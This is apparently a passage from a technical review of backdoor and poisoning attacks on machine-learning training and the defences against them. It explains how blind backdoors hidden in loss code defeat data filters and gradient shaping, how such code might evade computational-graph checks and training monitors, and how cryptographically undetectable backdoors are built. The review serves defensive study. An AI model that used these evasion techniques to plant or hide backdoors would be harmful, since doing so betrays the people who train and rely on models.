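The detector reports a class whose spread is far above the median for all classes. It removes the examples in that class that are farthest from the clean one, then recalculates and repeats.

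On CIFAR-10, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, the method found an average of 96.7% of the poisoned examples across 12 attacks and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found an average of 99.9% of the poisoned examples across eight attacks and wrongly flagged 0.14% of the clean ones.

Comparing classes does not work when every class is a target, as in two of the CIFAR-10 attacks, which moved each triggered image to the next class. In such cases, Yuan and colleagues use a fixed limit of 0.3 for the spread. With this limit they caught more than 97% of the poison, but they justify it with measurements from the same kind of experiment.

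In another test, the attacker knew the method and blended a faint trigger into images that already belonged to the target class. One version of this backdoor worked 88% of the time, and the standard detector found none of the poison. Comparing the gradients with 200 distant examples instead of one raised detection to nearly 100% and flagged 0.86% of the clean examples.

### Limiting the influence of each example

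An older defence does not try to identify the poison. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. They proposed gradient shaping, which reduces these differences before the optimizer takes its step. Their experiments used differentially private training, which shortens every example's gradient g to a maximum length C,

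g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

and then adds random noise.

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean gradients of length 1 and one poisoned gradient of length 50. The clean gradients add up to a length of at most 99, so the poisoned one has a large influence on the step. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of C = 2 shortens the poisoned one to 2 and leaves the others unchanged.

Gradient shaping worked well against a single poisoned example designed to make the model misclassify one chosen input. In a simple model of shopping records, a tight limit on gradient length reduced the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. Attackers who could add several poisoned examples still succeeded at least 94.7% of the time, though they needed 5.4 examples on average instead of 1.1. In a small neural network, noise strong enough to stop these attackers completely also reduced the network's accuracy by 61%.

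Hong and colleagues explain that shortened gradients can still add up when a batch contains several poisoned examples. Their stated scope excludes attackers who manipulate gradients directly.

### What the four defences assume

Telltale, BaDLoss, activation-gradient detection and gradient shaping differ in their calculations but rely on much the same argument:

1. The poisoned examples are in the dataset.
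2. They are a minority.
3. Their loss histories or gradients differ from those of clean examples.
4. The training code is honest, so a model trained without the poisoned examples, or with their influence reduced, will not learn the backdoor.

Activation-gradient detection relies on a different form of the minority assumption. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and all the poisoned examples have the same label, they make up about half of that class. The standard method needs most classes to be clean, rather than most examples in each class.

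A blind backdoor, which creates copies of each batch with the trigger added inside the loss code, undermines all four assumptions. The stored dataset contains no poisoned examples, so a detector could correctly report it clean even though the trained model has a backdoor.

In the basic attack, the hidden loss is part of every batch and every stored image can supply a triggered copy, so the poison is also not confined to a minority of the training data.

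The loss histories do not separate into two groups either. Let aᵢ be the main loss of example i on a given pass, and suppose that the triggered copies all have about the same hidden loss h. With a weight of α on the main task, the malicious code computes

αaᵢ + (1 − α)h

for example i. The difference between this value and the one for a known-clean example c is α(aᵢ − a_c), from which h has disappeared. The 250 reference examples in BaDLoss pass through the same code as everything else, so the attack shifts their histories too. If the defender records losses with a separate, honest function, h does not enter the histories at all.

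The hidden loss varies slightly between images. If the attacker wants triggered images labelled as hens, a triggered photograph of a real hen already has that label and should be easy to learn. A detector might therefore flag some of the real hen photographs, which make up about one in a thousand ImageNet images. Removing them would not remove the backdoor, because the code can make triggered copies of any image.

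Activation-gradient detection faces a similar difficulty. A backdoored model may process real hens and triggered images differently, but the stored hen class contains only real hens, so the detector has no triggered images to compare them with.

Retraining on filtered data fails because the new run uses the same loss code, which creates the hidden task again from the remaining images. A data company could also scan a dataset with uncompromised software and correctly declare it clean, but its customer could then train on it with a poisoned library.

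Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that some other detectors need backdoored examples to learn from, and code poisoning gives the defender none.

This remains a prediction for the three detectors from 2025, because none of the papers tests its method on poisoned code and all limit their claims to poisoned data. Alex and colleagues assume that the defender trains with "trusted, internal code" and state that BaDLoss is not designed for attacks that go beyond the dataset.

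### Gradient shaping against the blind backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested gradient shaping by further training a ResNet18 model on ImageNet with a maximum gradient length of 10 and a noise level of 0.05. They report that these settings were enough to mitigate an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data, but the settings did not stop the blind backdoor, which still reached 99.15% accuracy on its hidden task. Main-task accuracy was 66.01%, the same as for a clean model trained with the defence. The unprotected model had reached 69.1%, so the defence lowered main-task accuracy by about three percentage points.

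Under data poisoning, a poisoned example has its own gradient, so the defence can shorten it without changing the clean gradients. With malicious loss code, each example's gradient is already the sum of a part for the main task and a part for the hidden task. If these parts are (3, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (3, 1). Shortening the sum to length 1 gives about (0.95, 0.32), in which the main part is still three times as large as the hidden one.

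The noise does not favour the main task over the backdoor, because it averages out over many steps while both parts of the gradient keep pushing the model in consistent directions. Much stronger noise might stop the model from learning the backdoor, but it would probably harm the main task too.

This was a single experiment with one pair of settings, and the paper does not report how often the data-poisoning attack succeeded under the defence. The experiment also compares an attack on 1% of the examples with one that affects every batch. Gradient shaping might fail just as badly if half of the stored examples were poisoned. The result is good evidence that the defence depends on poison being rare, but it does not isolate the effect of moving the attack from the data to the code.

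### Attacks that still depend on particular examples

Some forms of objective poisoning do need altered data. AiSPY, which enlarges gradients inside the runtime, would fail if a filter removed its marked and mislabelled example from the dataset.

It is less clear whether a filter would find a single example. The smallest attacks in the Telltale and BaDLoss experiments used 25 poisoned images. If the company scanned the data with software that had not been tampered with, nothing would amplify the marked example's effect, and it would look like an ordinary labelling mistake. Telltale might well overlook it. Of the 81 poisoned images that Telltale missed in two experiments, 49 had not taught the model the backdoor, which suggests that poisoned images tend to look clean when they have no effect. BaDLoss might do better because it discards so much data, and because models often learn mislabelled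 images slowly.

The other possible exception is malicious code that attacks only some batches. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a version that saves computing time by changing 10% of the batches and replacing half the examples in each. So 5% of all training examples are poisoned, and each has its own gradient, which gradient shaping can shorten. They expect the defence to work better here but did not test this. The settings in their experiment had mitigated poisoning of 1%, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that shortening gradients helps much less when a batch contains many poisoned examples.

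Filters that work on stored examples would gain little from this restriction. If the code chose its batches and examples at random, each image would have a 5% chance of being replaced on every pass. After 30 passes, the code would have replaced about 79% of the images at least once, and it would have replaced known-clean examples as often as any others. Recording the loss of each batch instead of each example might work better, because the altered batches would then be the minority. The attacker could avoid that test by attacking every batch again, but this would slow training.

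## Watching the training software

A hidden loss term may leave no trace in the stored data, but the computer still has to calculate it, which takes operations that untampered training does not perform. A defender can therefore profile which operations run, in what order, and how much time and memory they use. Such a profile can reveal an attack even if the gradients look normal.

### The trusted computational graph

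PyTorch and similar frameworks compute the gradient using a computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from a model's parameters to the loss. In ordinary training, the graph has one path through the model's layers. The blind backdoor also runs the model on triggered copies of the batch, so its graph has another path through the same layers, plus the operations that combine the losses.

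Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence based on this difference. An expert builds the graph of the honest loss, checks it and signs it digitally, so that anyone can detect later changes. During training, a program compares each loss's graph with the signed one, and the two must match exactly. Counting calls to loss functions would not be enough, because malicious code can do the same arithmetic without calling them.

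The comparison has to run at every training step, because an attack that is active in only some steps can still produce an effective backdoor, and the attack may not start until late in training.

The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss and cannot tamper with the signed graph. The first assumption is demanding, because a malicious package usually runs with the same permissions as the rest of the training program and could also replace the function that compares the graphs.

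Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype with Graphviz, a library for drawing graphs, but did not measure how many attacked or honest runs it would flag. An exact comparison should cause no false alarms as long as the honest graph stays the same. But the honest graph can change if the model sends different inputs through different layers, or if a framework update replaces one operation with another.

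The check should also detect the storage terms of Song and colleagues. These add a direct path from the parameters to the loss, although they do not run the model again.

The less compute-intensive version of the blind backdoor, which replaces half of the examples in 10% of the batches, might evade the graph check. If the code swapped the images and labels before the model ran, one pass could serve both tasks. The graph records operations, not image content, so it could match the signed graph exactly. The attacker would lose control over how the two tasks are weighted, but might not need it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to evade the check while preserving main-task accuracy, and nobody appears to have tested this version against it. A defender could guard against it by comparing the batch the model receives with the one the data loader supplied.

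### Extra time and memory

The hidden task adds computation, which can be roughly estimated in units of one run of the model on one batch. Computing the gradient usually takes about 2 more units, so an honest training step takes about 3.

| Training step | Running the model | Computing gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Backdoor with fixed weights | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Backdoor with adaptive weights | 2 | 8 | 10 |

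With adaptive weights, the malicious code computes each task's gradient to set the weights before the training program computes the gradient of the combined loss. Memory use rises too, because the framework keeps the intermediate results of both passes until it has computed the gradient.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the extra time and memory but reported them only in a chart. They doubted that owners would notice, because stable baselines are rarely available. The time per step depends on the hardware, the batch size and many other settings, and someone training a new model may never have run the same configuration.

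An attack that starts partway through training is easier to notice than one that is active from the start, because the steps before the attack provide a baseline. If the computation per step suddenly rose from 3 units to 10 while the settings stayed the same, the owner would have good reason to investigate.

The attacker can also keep the added computation very small. The version of the blind backdoor that needs less computation leaves the number of examples unchanged. By the same rough count, adaptive weights would raise the computation for an altered batch from 3 to 5 units and the average by about 7%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Fixed weights would add almost no computation.

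### Rules learned from healthy runs

Software engineers have developed more thorough checks to find accidental faults. These faults are often silent, so training continues without an error message but produces a worse model. In 2022, for example, a fault in a training library affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. For certain layers that were supposed to stay identical across processors, the library limited the size of gradients on only one graphics processor. The run used 384 processors, and the copies of these layers drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed.

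Testing the model before training would miss most faults like this. *torchtest2*, a tool for such tests, was released in November 2026 with an analysis of 18 real silent errors. *torchtest2* (2026) reports that no test of the model alone could have caught 15 of them, because they were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop or the communication between processors.

TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, introduced, checks a run while it is in progress. It uses invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training, and learns them from programs that are known to work:

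1. It runs a healthy program and logs the function calls and the changes to the model and optimizer.
2. It fills in general templates to produce possible rules, such as "these two variables always have the same value" or "this function always calls that one".
3. It finds the cases in the log where each rule held and where it failed.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups, and discards the rule if there is none.

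The rule that processors should hold the same parameters would have exposed the BLOOM fault. In healthy training, this rule fails 38 times for every time it holds, because large models split most of their parameters across processors. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would therefore have discarded it. From a run on two processors, TrainCheck found that the rule is reliable when applied only to parameters that are not split.

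Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient size for anomalies together caught two. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs. The test was only partly independent, because 14 of the 20 errors were new but the other six came from the collection that the researchers had studied while designing the system.

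TrainCheck needs suitable examples to learn its rules from. It caught 91% of the errors it was able to detect when the rules came from two runs of the same program under different settings, and 82% when they came from two similar programs. It slowed most training by less than 2%, although one very small model took 1.6 times as long to train.

On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-positive rate was below 2% after it had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% after two or three. The paper does not specify what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of the rules, a program checked against 100 rules could still produce one or two false alarms.

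Rules learned from a poorly matched program produce many more false alarms. In one case, Jiang and colleagues checked a faulty language-model program against rules learned from a single program of a different kind. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the fault. Another 26 were reported because the model never used a function it was not supposed to use. The researchers found such false alarms easy to dismiss, but someone looking for an attack might have to investigate each one.

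### Accidental faults are not attackers

TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors, but these were bugs that nobody had designed to pass a check. The experiments included no attacks, so they don't measure how well TrainCheck detects objective poisoning.

TrainCheck would probably miss a blind backdoor. Most of its templates describe things that must happen, such as the optimizer changing the parameters. A hidden loss adds operations without removing any, so these rules would still hold. TrainCheck also stores parameters and gradients only as hashes, short codes that show whether two sets of values are equal but not how they differ. It could detect that a gradient had changed between steps, which is normal, but not that the gradient pointed towards another task.

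Developers can add their own templates. For example, a rule that the model runs exactly once per step would catch the usual form of the blind backdoor. The rule would work like the trusted graph, except that the software would learn the normal pattern instead of relying on an expert's signature.

An attacker could also interfere with the monitor. TrainCheck modifies Python functions inside the training program, where malicious code may be able to modify them again. TrainCheck also cannot monitor the logic of components written in lower-level languages.

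### Comparing values with independent code

Other tools check the values computed during training. *TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate values of a program that trains on many processors with those of a trusted reference, and uses a mathematical bound on rounding errors to set the allowed difference. *TTrace* reports that faulty programs can have much the same loss and gradient size as correct ones, so watching those two curves is not a reliable way to detect faults.

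The most direct test of an objective comes from Plumbline, a system that Amazon uses in production. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe checks that cover training from the data to the finished model. Each check compares the software with a reference that the software did not produce. One recalculates the loss from the model's predictions and the parameter update from its gradients. Another runs a training step and compares the gradient g with g_ref, the gradient from an independent implementation, by computing

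s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

separately for each type of layer. The check fails if s is more than four times the normal noise. To estimate that noise, Plumbline measures how much two runs of the same training step differ, and how much the reference changes with the precision of its arithmetic. It uses the larger of the two.

This test would catch the earlier example of adaptive weights, in which the honest gradient was (1, 0) and the poisoned one was (0.8, 0.4). Here s is about 0.45. If the normal noise were 0.02, the limit would be 0.08, so the poisoned gradient would fail.

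In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five language models, 32 of them silent. These too were accidental faults. Wen and colleagues designed Plumbline to check a configuration before a long run begins, so it could miss an attack that activates later. The gradient check uses only the model's first layers to save computing power. A shortened model probably has a high loss, so code that waits for the loss to fall would stay inactive during the check. Plumbline also runs the full training recipe for 100 steps, but this test checks that the run is stable and follows the recipe, and a blind backdoor could meet both conditions.

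The comparison also depends on the reference being independent. Wen and colleagues point out that the check cannot detect a bug in code that the framework and the reference share. It would miss a backdoor in that code for the same reason.

### Repeating part of a run

A defender can extend the comparison to the actual training run by repeating some of it. Repeating all of it is difficult. Two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different models, so there is no single correct result to compare with, according to *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying scientific training runs. Even with the same starting weights, different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

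*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer log how values are rounded. An auditor then repeats the run with the same data order, starting weights and loss function, and follows the log wherever a value could round either way. Each side saves checkpoints at fixed intervals and combines their hashes into a single code. If the codes match, the checkpoints do too. A match is strong evidence about the objective, but the auditor has to do at least as much computing as the original run.

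*SciCheck* has a verifier repeat only a few short segments of training. The trainer publishes hashes of its checkpoints and batches so that it cannot change them later. The verifier picks the segments, repeats them from the saved checkpoints and accepts small differences due to rounding. An anomaly detector also examines the whole run, and the verifier limits the share of steps that may look unusual.

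The chance of catching an attack depends on when the attack is active. If it affects a share p of the segments and the verifier picks k of them at random, all k miss it with probability of about

(1 − p)^k

Suppose that malicious code is active only in the last tenth of training. Checking 20 segments would miss it 12% of the time, and checking 44 would miss it less than 1% of the time. At 50 steps each, 44 segments total 2,200 steps, or 2.2% of a 100,000-step run. The version of the blind backdoor that alters 10% of batches at random would be even easier to catch, since a single 50-step segment would contain at least one altered batch 99.5% of the time.

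These figures assume that the verifier's software is clean and detects every altered step. Repeating the segments with the same poisoned library would not reveal the poisoning, and a profile of honest training has the same limitation.

### Proving that the procedure was followed

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a calculation without exposing the data, so they suit a party that does not trust the trainer and is not allowed to see the data. For instance, if a split-learning server had to prove that each gradient came from the agreed loss, it could not send gradients from a discriminator instead. A company that only distrusts its own libraries has the data and can check the training by repeating a few steps, which takes much less computation.

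*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs by what they certify. A proof of training certifies every step, including the model's predictions, the gradient and the parameter update, for data and weights that the trainer has committed to. A training audit certifies a narrower property, such as whether the trainer shortened every example's gradient and added the promised noise.

Proving every training step still takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it involves far more computation and each step depends on the previous ones. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take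 about 104 days. *zkLLMPoT* describes the computation needed to prove the full training of a large language model as prohibitive.

Their own method is much faster because it leaves out the training procedure. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the benchmarked operations took 41 to 59 seconds. With 13 billion parameters it took 131 seconds, and checking a proof took less than half a second.

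This prevents a trainer from lying about a model's performance, but it would not expose a backdoor, because an auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test texts. Liang and colleagues state that their proof applies to the checkpoint, not the process that produced it. Only the slower kind of proof covers the training objective.

### Attacks that would remain

Every check works at some level of the software, and an attacker can act below that level. A trusted graph describes how the program computes the loss, so it would not reveal AiSPY, which changes the gradient afterwards. Rahaman and colleagues note that signed packages and reproducible builds do not stop such an attack, because they confirm which software is installed, not what it does to the gradients. Plumbline's checks run the real training software, but they would miss AiSPY because it acts only when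 it detects its marked example, which a fixed set of test texts would not contain. Repeating the affected steps on clean software would expose the attack.

Poisoning is harder to detect when the trainer faithfully follows a poisoned procedure. If a malicious term was already in the loss function when the parties agreed on it, the signed graph would include the term, a repeated run would reproduce it and a proof of training would certify it. A corrupted reward model causes the same problem. In these cases, someone has to examine the loss code or the preference data before anyone signs or commits to them.

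## How far the reported detection rates carry

A defender who receives an alarm needs to know what share of alarms come from attacked runs. The true-positive rate does not give this share, which depends heavily on how common attacks are.

### How many alarms are true

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out this share for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Let p be the share of runs that someone attacks, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

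share of alarms that are true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If attackers tamper with one run in 1,000 and the detector catches every attack, 1,000 runs produce one true alarm. SplitOut's 14% false-positive rate on CIFAR-100 would add about 140 false alarms, so about 0.7% of the alarms would be true. Its 2% rate on CIFAR-10 would add about 20 false alarms, so about 4.8% would be true. The table extends the calculation to other rates, still assuming that the detector catches every attack.

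| Share of runs attacked | 14% false positives | 2% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.7% | 34% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 44% | 85% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row applies to real training. If attacks are rare, improving the true-positive rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. In the top row, with a 2% false-positive rate, 4.8% of alarms would be true if the detector caught every attack, and 4.7% if it caught 98% of them. Axelsson likewise concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. Studies of industrial plants suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

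An alarm can still be useful if it leads to a second check. If a second test also had a 2% false-positive rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 71% of double alarms in the top row would be true. But the errors of two similar tests are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag the same unusual but honest participants. Repeating a few training steps on clean software is a better second check because it fails for different reasons.

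SplitOut's rates cover only the first pass through the data. If every later pass carried the same independent 2% risk of a false alarm, a run of ten passes would have an 18% chance of raising at least one.

### What 100 runs can show

SplitOut raised no false alarms in 100 honest runs on MNIST, but its true false-positive rate there could still be well above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 100 runs is

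(1 − f)^100

A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 honest training runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.95%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were attacked and the detector caught every attack, only about 3.3% of alarms would be true. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm, which is feasible for a small image network but not for a large language model.

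Error rates estimated from small counts are uncertain even when the counts are not zero. Two false alarms in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate of about 0.24% to 7%. If one run in 1,000 is attacked, the share of alarms raised by real attacks could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 29%. Detection rates are also uncertain, since a detector that caught all of 100 attacked runs might still miss almost 3% of such attacks.

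These intervals cover only random variation among similar runs. The 100 runs had different random starting weights but the same dataset, network and settings, so even 10,000 more would not show how the detector performs on another task. Changing the conditions can matter far more than sampling error, as SplitOut's false alarms with a mismatched copy of the server's network showed. A defender cannot do these calculations for SafeSplit, which has no published false-positive rate.

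### How many steps it takes to detect a weak attack

Most attacks in these experiments changed the gradient greatly. Weaker attacks take longer to detect, and a standard calculation gives a rough estimate of how much longer.

Suppose that the attack adds a constant shift d to one component of the gradient, in a direction that the defender knows. In honest training, this component has a known average m and varies from step to step with standard deviation s. The defender averages it over n steps. If the steps are independent, the average has a standard deviation of s/√n, and the defender raises an alarm when it exceeds

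m + z₁s/√n

The constant z₁ sets the false-positive rate and is 3.09 for a rate of 0.1%. During an attack, the average is centred on m + d. For the detector to catch 90% of attacks, this centre must lie z₂ = 1.28 standard deviations above the limit, so

d = (z₁ + z₂)s/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)²s²/d²

If the noise is ten times as large as the shift, n is 4.37² × 100, or about 1,900 steps. Detecting an attack half as strong takes four times as many steps, about 7,600. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% has a much smaller effect, raising n from 1,900 to about 3,100.

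Real training breaks the assumptions behind this formula, usually in the attacker's favour. The defender seldom knows the direction of the shift and may have to test whether the whole gradient has moved. Let the gradient have p components with equal, independent noise. Multiplied by n/s², the squared distance between the measured average and the honest one has an expected value of p and a standard deviation of about √(2p). The shift adds only nd²/s², so the defender needs roughly

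n = (z₁ + z₂)√(2p)s²/d²

For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of ResNet18, this is two million steps instead of 1,900. Training on ImageNet for 90 passes in batches of 256 takes only about 450,000 steps.

Successive gradients are not independent either, because the weights barely change between steps. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the average is less precise, and the required number of steps rises from 1,900 to about 5,700. An attacker can also act only part of the time. A shift present in a tenth of the steps has a tenth of the effect on the average, so detecting it takes 100 times as many steps.

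The honest average m causes more trouble because it changes as the model learns. A defender who estimates it from k honest steps adds the error of that estimate to the error of the measurement, and the condition becomes

1/n + 1/k = d²/((z₁ + z₂)²s²)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 1/1,900, so a profile of 1,000 honest steps could not reach the required accuracy, no matter how long the defender watched the real run.

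Training also adjusts the model to the attack. In the first section's one-parameter example, the poisoned run settles where its own gradient is zero, as a monitor would expect at the end of training, so the shift is visible only when that gradient is compared with the clean gradient at the same weights. A defender who can compute the clean gradient on the same batch, as Plumbline does, also removes the variation between batches. If this reduced the noise from ten times the shift to a tenth of it, the formula would give 0.19, so a single step would be enough.

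### Testing against an informed attacker

Reported detection rates cover only the attacks that researchers chose to test, and a real attacker can choose a different one. A detector that always catches 19 kinds of attack and always misses a twentieth has an average detection rate of 95%, but its rate is zero against an attacker who knows which kind it misses and uses it.

The most developed standards for this problem come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a finished model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model, which sets out what an attacker can see and do. The paper also suggests running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. For training runs,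 suppose two attacks each evade a detector in 40 of 100 runs, and never in the same run. An attacker who can predict which will work evades detection in 80.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that nothing justifies assuming the attacker is unaware of the defence, and it calls tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Researchers developed existing attacks against earlier defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence only because of an easily corrected error.

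A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined 13 defences whose evaluations had all included adaptive attacks, and found improved attacks that defeated every one. It recommends designing attacks by hand for each defence and using attacks built for earlier defences only as a sanity check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, notes that many academic evaluations still use non-adaptive attacks.

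By this standard, SplitOut's perfect score against SplitSpy is a sanity check, because SplitSpy targets SplitGuard, not SplitOut. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that SplitOut could also catch unknown attacks, since it learns only from honest gradients. This is plausible if the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knew about SplitOut could add a penalty for straying from honest gradients, which a server could estimate from similar public data. The experiments did not include such an attack. SafeSplit's tests came closer to the standard because the attackers trained against the detector's own measures.

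The standard allows limits on what the attacker knows. Someone who plants malicious code in a library cannot see the profile that a defender later records, so a fair test can keep that profile secret, but it must assume the attacker knows the detection method. If a detector keeps learning during training, an attacker may also be able to teach it to treat the attack as normal. Axelsson described this weakness in intrusion detection in 2000.

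### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Failed attacks, however well designed, cannot prove that a detector is safe. For some models, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their setting, a client hires an untrusted provider to train a classifier. The provider keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model classifies it differently.

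A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n sets the level of security. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|

shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. These two probabilities are the true-positive and false-positive rates. A test that flags 2% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones.

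One construction works for any model, but only against tests that send the model inputs and observe its outputs. The provider adds a circuit that reads part of the input as a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspects the weights might still find the circuit.

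Two other constructions withstand tests that see the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The main one uses random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Honest training draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution, keeps it fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The malicious provider chooses a secret key k and draws the vectors so that every gᵢ·k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, a shift of 3.5 turns cos(2π × 0.1), which is 0.81, into cos(2π × 3.6), which is −0.81. Since every term in the sum changes sign, so does the classification.

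Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones could also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Solving that problem would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

The second construction applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means detecting slightly increased variance along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. Its guarantee is weaker because, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a test's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

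### What this means for someone who watches training

In the Fourier construction, the provider runs the agreed algorithm with the agreed data and loss function, and the gradients are correct for the weights. The provider manipulates only the random numbers that set the first layer, so the attack falls outside objective poisoning.

Monitoring this training run would not expose the backdoor. A monitor relies on losses, gradients and updates, which anyone can compute efficiently from the first layer and the data. If a monitor could recognise attacked runs, a tester could efficiently test any first layer by simulating the rest of training and applying the monitor, which the proof rules out. Checking recomputed gradients or a signed computational graph would not expose the backdoor either, because both would match.

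The attack fails if the provider cannot manipulate the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the client supply them, that the provider prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. These measures suit a provider that supplies only computing power. A provider that also designs the training is much harder to check.

Recomputing the agreed gradient on clean software would still reveal a poisoned loss, so the theorem does not imply that one is undetectable. The theorem strengthens the case for monitoring training, because an attack may leave evidence during the run that no efficient test could find in the finished model. It does not cover deep networks in which training changes every layer.

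Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any neural network can be rewritten as one of similar size that has the same outputs but a gradient of zero for every loss. Fine-tuning such a network would never remove its backdoor. But a gradient monitor would detect the network immediately, because ordinary networks do not have zero gradients for every loss.

### Later constructions

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The attacker picks a secret vector z of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. The network then produces nearly the same output for x and x + z, even though the two inputs differ considerably. As in the Fourier construction, the attacker does not tamper with the data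 or the weight updates.

The guarantee holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, the tester's true-positive and false-positive rates can differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 times as many columns as rows, the limit is about ten percentage points. An efficient test can come close to this limit. The result also requires integer inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

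Bogdanov and colleagues report a weakness in the 2022 Fourier backdoor as well. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the key, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

This kind of backdoor is also easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used only standard numerical software, so the attack needs no specialised cryptographic tools. They found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models in weights or behaviour. This is limited evidence of undetectability, because a better algorithm could find differences that ordinary statistical tests miss, and the team did not reproduce the reduction to lattice problems.

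Other researchers have tried to hide backdoors in ordinary image classifiers by editing the weights after training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved that their backdoors are undetectable in convolutional networks and vision transformers under the sparse PCA assumption. In their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. But the proof compares the backdoored model with the original weights plus random noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that such weights do not arise naturally. Eggen and colleagues' own method avoids this comparison, but they only conjecture that its backdoors are undetectable.

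Direct edits to the weights leave no trace in the gradients. An owner could detect them by comparing the delivered weights with the final checkpoint, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has no such checkpoint.

### Defences that do not test the finished model

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper suggests averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which works if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can change an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some tasks a defender can provably weaken or remove a backdoor using only the model's outputs. These guarantees require the true relationship between inputs and labels to have a suitable mathematical structure.

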